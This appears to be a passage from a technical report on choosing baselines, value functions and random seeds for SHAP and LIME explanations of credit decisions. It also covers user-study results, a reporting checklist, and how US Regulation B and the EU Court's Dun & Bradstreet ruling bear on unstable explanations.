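A hand-written model avoids this problem. For example, a lender could test LIME on the rule that refuses everyone who uses more than 60% of their available credit. The test would rule out quartile bins for that rule, because they can give an approved and a refused applicant the same score. An image with a planted dark object could show that a method with a black baseline gives dark pixels too little weight.

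Planted cases are also good for testing estimators, because the researcher can calculate the exact scores, as Olsen and Christensen did with artificial features.

However, full knowledge of a model doesn't determine the right baseline. We know exactly how the toy credit-risk model works, yet the baselines (0, 0), (1, 5) and (3, 2) give three different explanations. A test that accepted only one of them would need an assumption about which comparison the applicant wanted.

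Similarly, a test that requires a score of zero for a column the model never uses rules out conditional Shapley values only because the researcher has already decided that the explanation should describe the model's inputs rather than the information they carry.

Settings that work well for a planted case may not work for the real model. A kernel width that suits a smooth test model may be too wide for a model with sharp thresholds. A lender can reduce this risk by using its own table of applicants and planting several rules of different complexity, but it still has to assume that at least one rule resembles its model.

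### Local fit and stability

For LIME, a user can choose the settings whose surrogate best fits the original model near the input, or follow OptiLIME in balancing fit against stability. Either approach can rule out a surrogate that describes the model badly. But each kernel width defines its own neighbourhood, so a high $R^2$ at two widths means only that each surrogate fits well in its own neighbourhood.

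Sometimes fit doesn't help with the choice of width. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^3$, the input is $x = 0$, and LIME is run without bins, so that its weighted samples follow a normal distribution centered on zero. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the surrogate's slope is 0.75, and if it is 1, the slope is 3. $R^2$ is 0.6 in both cases and would be 0.6 at any other width, although the slope could be any positive number.

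Stability is also a limited guide to choosing settings. If reruns with the same settings disagree, the user can conclude that the sampling budget is too small. But the quantity with the most stable scores may be a worse one to estimate. For example, summarizing the background data with k-means made SHAP's scores more consistent across reruns but moved them further from the scores computed with the full training data.

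A smoother, more stable heatmap can also hide differences between models. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Someone comparing those heatmaps and gradients might overestimate how alike the two networks are.

Robustness to small changes in the input is no better for choosing a target. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight value functions, and the one that draws absent values uniformly from a fixed range had the most robust scores on average. But it ignores how common those values are in the data, and reviewers tended to find its explanations confusing.

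### Asking which explanations help people

If explanations are meant to support decisions, another option is to choose the settings that help people decide well. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in 2026. Participants reviewed cases from five datasets covering credit, income, maternal health and payment fraud. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores. They judged whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

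The table shows the results for all eight value functions. The deletion score here is based on how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and lower is better. For confidence and accuracy, a value of 1.20 means the odds were 20% higher than without an explanation. Clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Value function | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
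| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual records | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
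| Rows with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity, and the median review took about 16% longer with it than without an explanation. Using rows with selected model outputs gave the best insertion score, but reviewers often found these explanations confusing too. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the automatic measures with the ratings for individual cases and found that none of the standard measures predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the scores on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

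The zero baseline's lead in the deletion results is uncertain because those results varied considerably between datasets and models. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also don't specify what replaced the deleted features. If they used zeros, the test would have favoured the zero baseline.

The most worrying result is that conditional scores raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% but left accuracy unchanged. A lender that chose settings by how confident its staff felt could end up with explanations that make them trust wrong predictions. Choosing by clarity instead would favour drawing each absent feature separately, which creates more unrealistic records than the marginal form.

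The accuracy results don't show which of the eight value functions is most useful, or whether they are all equally useful. For the value function with the highest accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7 times the odds without an explanation, so a worthwhile improvement is possible. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The explanations came from the fast networks, which were less accurate for some value functions than for others.

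Accuracy in this study means that the reviewer's decision matched the real outcome. This is a sensible criterion for fraud analysts, but a refused applicant needs to know which features the model used. An explanation could misstate those features and still help an analyst catch a fraud.

User studies can rule out explanations that confuse people, slow them down or make them overconfident. They need to be combined with a check of the model's behaviour because they can't show that an explanation describes the model correctly.

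### Starting from the question

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms someone prefers. Axioms can help people choose a method but not a baseline, since integrated gradients satisfies completeness with any baseline. The choice of baseline has to depend on what the recipient wants to know.

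Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. False positives harm the applicant, who should see the prediction change after acting on a listed feature. The scientist may accept some false positives to avoid missing a promising lead, since they can use domain knowledge to rule out the false ones. By this reasoning, the marginal value function is better for the applicant, while the conditional one may suit the scientist.

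Suppose a refused applicant asks, "Why is my risk 12 when you approve people with a risk of up to 6?" This question rules out a baseline of (0, 0), because the scores would account for all 12 points instead of the 6 above the limit. It also rules out using everyone on file as background data if their average risk is about 12.

But it still allows several references. An applicant with 1 missed payment and 6 credit lines has a risk of 6, and so does one with 2 missed payments and 3 credit lines. Using the first as the reference attributes all 6 points to the missed payments, while using the second attributes them all to the credit lines. Both explanations answer the question as the applicant worded it.

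A more specific question narrows the choice further. If the applicant wants to know what they can still change, (2, 3) is a better reference than (1, 6), because they can close credit lines but can't undo a missed payment. If they want to know how they differ from the people the lender approved, the background should contain those people.

A faithfulness test becomes more useful once the lender has chosen a question and used it to set the reference. The lender no longer needs the test to choose between questions, and can run it with the same reference to check whether an explanation answers the chosen one. With (2, 3) as the reference, for example, the lender can change the applicant's credit lines from 6 to 3 and confirm that the risk falls from 12 to 6.

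When several references are equally defensible, the lender can explain the prediction with each one and see which findings hold for all of them. The refused applicant's credit lines raise the risk relative to both approved applicants on file, (1, 5) and (3, 2). The missed payments raise it relative to the first but lower it relative to the second, so only the finding about credit lines holds for both.

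## Reporting the settings and stability of an explanation given to a person

A loan applicant needs a short explanation they can understand. An auditor, or an expert acting for the applicant, needs enough detail to reproduce the attribution scores and find out how they would differ if the lender had chosen other settings.

### What to record

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposed an early reporting template for explanation methods. The template covers a method's function, operation, usability, safety and validation, and Sokol and Flach filled it in for LIME. They advise stating whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation. But a fact sheet describes a method, so it doesn't record which background rows or seed a lender used to explain one applicant's prediction.

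Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They present it as a proposal, not an adopted standard. The table applies it to Alice, the German Credit applicant from the start of this report, who is number 187 in the dataset Hwang and colleagues used.

| Item | What to report | Applicant 187 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | FT-Transformer trained on 790 applicants; probability of bad credit risk, 0.94 |
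| R2 | Features and display | Sixteen original columns, ranked by absolute score |
| R3 | Reference | 100 random training rows, drawn again for each of five runs |
| R4 | Value function | Marginal |
| R5 | Path or coalitions | Kernel SHAP, at most 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions |
| R6 | Axioms | Completeness in every run; the other Shapley axioms hold exactly only for the target |
| R7 | Budget, seeds and uncertainty | Seeds 0, 42, 84, 126 and 168; range of each score over the runs |
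| R8 | Sanity check | None reported |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | No two runs with the same top three; no faithfulness test |
| R10 | Known weaknesses | Correlated features, so some combined records may be unrealistic |

For R8, a lender could replace the network's weights with random numbers and explain the same prediction again. If the scores hardly change, they don't depend on what the network learned. The lender needs to do this only once for each version of the model.

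Several items need more detail for a single decision than for a research paper. For R1, the lender should keep the trained model itself, because the training code and data are not enough to reproduce it. When Hwang and colleagues retrained their models with new seeds, the explanations on German Credit generally changed more than when they reran only the explainer.

The lender should also store the prediction and the average prediction for the background. The scores plus that average must equal the prediction, so a reviewer who finds a mismatch knows that the model is not the one the lender explained. Hwang and colleagues found such mismatches between separate runs of their neural networks. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the predicted probability differed by up to 0.216.

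The ten items do not include the version of the attribution software, although a change of version can change the target. In one run, applicant 187's credit history ranked eleventh with a score of at least 0.005, so that run must have given nonzero scores to at least eleven features. Kernel SHAP now keeps ten by default, so someone who repeated the analysis with today's defaults would compute something different.

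The checklist also only partly covers agreement between reruns. R9 calls for a stability measure, but two of the three suggested kinds measure robustness to input changes instead. R7 calls for variance estimates only "where feasible".

Sarpong and Commey's own example of a completed checklist has gaps of this kind. It describes Tree SHAP on a credit-risk model with 14 columns and 1,000 reference rows. Under R7, they write that there is no sampling error. This is true only relative to those 1,000 rows, which may be a random sample of the training data. For R9, they give a faithfulness measure but no stability measure, although the item requires both.

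A complete record matters most when someone challenges the explanation, for example when the applicant's expert obtains a different list of reasons. Once both sides have confirmed that they explained the same output and features, Sarpong and Commey suggest comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring each side's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The two sides have a real disagreement only if all of these match. The expert can't make these comparisons without the lender's record.

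### Fixing the random seed

If a lender fixes the random seed, the software can draw the same background rows and coalitions every time and return the same scores. An auditor can then confirm that the reported scores came from the stated procedure. However, fixing the seed does not bring the scores any closer to the values they estimate.

In the toy credit-risk model, about 7% of random draws of 100 background rows give the applicant's missed payments the wrong sign. If the lender's fixed seed produces one of those draws, a reviewer who reruns the explanation with that seed will get exactly the same result, including the wrong sign.

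Using one fixed seed for everybody can also give many applicants the same error. Half the rows in the lender's file are (1, 5) and half are (3, 2). If 41 or fewer of the 100 fixed rows are (1, 5), every applicant with 2 missed payments and between 5 and 8 credit lines gets a negative score for missed payments, although the score relative to the whole file is positive. If the lender drew new rows for each applicant, the errors would at least differ from person to person.

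Reliability has to be tested with different seeds, as Hwang and colleagues did. The lender can then record all the seeds so that a reviewer can repeat every run.

A recorded seed isn't always enough to reproduce a run. Kernel SHAP's coalition seed had no effect in Hwang and colleagues' German Credit runs, and the same seed can select different rows after a software update. Storing the background rows the software used, along with the scores from each run, is safer.

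### Fixing the settings in advance

A lender should choose its settings before it sees the decision they will explain. Otherwise, the choice can depend on which explanation looks best.

This can happen without bad intent. Suppose an analyst tries the three baselines that gave the toy applicant three different explanations under integrated gradients, and keeps the explanation that ranks missed payments first because they expected missed payments to matter. The analyst then presents their own expectation to the applicant as a finding about the model. Checking the calculation won't reveal this, because all three explanations are exact. An interested party could also deliberately pick a background that makes the decision look better.

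Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one canonical explanation. This is reasonable for a published study, whose readers may be able to try other baselines. A loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so knowing the baseline protects them much less if it was poorly chosen.

A written policy for each version of the model can fix the comparison group, the value function, the output scale and the number of reasons. It should also fix the number of runs and what to do when features are tied. The comparison group can depend on the applicant, as long as the rule for choosing it leaves the analyst no choice. "Last year's approved applicants within five years of the applicant's age" is such a rule, though it needs a fallback for applicants with too few matches.

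The budget can stay open, because a larger one doesn't change the question. The policy only needs to state when to stop.

The lender still has to test the policy on models with known behaviour, because a setting fixed in advance can be a poor one. If it later finds a fault, it can change the policy for future applicants and explain the earlier decisions again, keeping both versions on file. If an applicant asks a question that the policy doesn't cover, such as what they could change before applying again, the lender can add a second explanation and label it as an answer to that question.

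### The five runs for applicant 187

Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of the scores over several runs instead of the scores from one run. This is their report for applicant 187:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
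| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

A feature counts as part of the stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Applicant 187 has no features in the stable core, while the median German Credit applicant has three.

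Some results were still the same in all five runs. The top three features always came from these six, never from the other ten. The top-ranked feature was always savings status, checking account status or credit amount. All six features also had positive scores in every run, meaning that each raised the predicted risk.

The report also shows that one of the reasons in Alice's first list was there because of an outlying score. Existing credit lines scored 0.084 in one run, but the median score equals the minimum, so in at least three of the five runs the score was only about 0.004. A letter based on the unusual run would have told her that her existing credit lines were a main reason for the refusal.

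Hwang and colleagues describe the four-of-five rule as illustrative, and five runs are too few to make it dependable. A feature that makes the top three in half of all possible runs has a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five. If the rule requires 16 of 20 runs instead, that chance falls to 0.6%, while a feature that makes the top three in 90% of runs passes about 96% of the time.

### What the lender could tell the applicant

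From these five runs, the lender could truthfully write something like this:

> Our model estimated a 94% probability that you are a bad credit risk. To find the reasons, we compared your application with five random samples of earlier applicants. Your savings, your checking account, the amount and length of the loan, your credit history and your existing credit lines raised the estimate in all five comparisons. The factor that mattered most varied between comparisons.

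The lender couldn't truthfully name "the three main reasons", because each run gave a different set of three. It also couldn't promise that higher savings would lead to approval, because a positive score shows only that savings raised the predicted risk relative to the background. To find out whether a change in savings alone would bring the risk below the limit, the lender can change the savings status in the record and run the model again.

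It is still unclear how best to communicate this kind of variation to people without technical training, and Hwang and colleagues leave the question to future work. Giving an applicant six unranked reasons is honest, but it may not help them much.

For a single applicant, the lender can do better by removing the variation before writing the letter. This requires evaluating all 65,536 coalitions with all 790 training rows, or about 52 million predictions. That would take roughly an hour and twenty minutes on one graphics processor at the speed of Hwang and colleagues' run on Give Me Some Credit. If the limit on the number of features is also switched off, the scores would be the exact marginal scores relative to the full training data and would not change between runs.

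If two exact scores are almost equal, the lender should present them as equally important. The applicant also needs to know that the comparison was with all earlier applicants and not, for example, only those the lender approved.

### US rules on reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this requirement, describes two acceptable methods for finding the reasons behind a decision based on a credit score, but doesn't require any single method, in the version online in August 2026.

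Both methods select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The first uses the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

The choice of group can change the main reason. Suppose a scorecard adds points for two factors and requires 45, and the applicant has 30.

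| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the limit | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 24 |

The applicant scored 5 points lower on payment history and 12 points lower on length of residence than people just above the limit, so length of residence is the main reason under that comparison. When the comparison is with all applicants, the gaps are 20 and 14 points, and payment history becomes the main reason. The commentary allows either explanation.

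For a scorecard like this one, both methods amount to SHAP with a marginal value function. If the total is a sum of separate points $s_i(x_i)$, the exact marginal score of factor $i$ with $n$ people as the background is

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_i\big(x_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Each factor's score is the applicant's points minus the group's average, so the most negative scores identify the same factors. A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, and the commentary doesn't explain how to apply the comparison to it. SHAP with one of the two groups as the background is a natural way to extend the comparison to such a model, but the commentary doesn't mention SHAP, so a lender can't assume that the results count as substantially similar.

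The commentary also requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. This seems to rule out naming a feature that the model never uses, such as the column of reminder letters, which gets a positive score under the conditional value function. A baseline of zeros is hard to match to either comparison group, since few real applicants have an income of zero.

### The EU ruling on automated credit assessments

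The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information the assessment company gave her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

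The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The Court didn't prescribe a comparison group. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), it may be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the toy applicant, the lender could write that with 3 credit lines instead of 6, the risk would have been 6 instead of 12, low enough for approval. This statement needs no background data or random seed, and anyone with the model can check it. The lender still has to choose which change to mention, since having 1 missed payment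 instead of 2 would also have led to approval.

The case also shows how an explanation for the applicant differs from a record for a reviewer. The Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores computed with the same rule over the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the information could be checked. An auditor could use this material, but it would not by itself be the concise explanation that the Court requires.

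A full record of a SHAP explanation includes other people's applications, because they serve as the background rows. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A lender could similarly describe the comparison group to the applicant and keep the rows for a regulator.

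### Whether these rules address instability

Neither the US commentary nor the EU Court's account of what an explanation must contain mentions random seeds, repeated runs or explanations that change between runs. The two US methods, in their original form, don't vary between runs. The lender can calculate the group averages once, while developing the scoring system, and comparing the same applicant with them again gives the same result.

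The general requirements may still apply to unstable explanations. Under the US commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Applicant 187 has six candidate reasons. A letter based on one run could omit a factor that ranks first in another run, and the applicant could reasonably argue that it left out a principal reason.

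An EU applicant could make a similar argument from the words "actually applied". The network made the decision without drawing any background rows, so if the reasons in the letter depend on which 100 rows the software drew afterwards, they partly describe that draw rather than how the network used the applicant's data. These arguments are inferences from the general wording of the rules, and neither text specifies how much variation between runs would make an explanation unacceptable.
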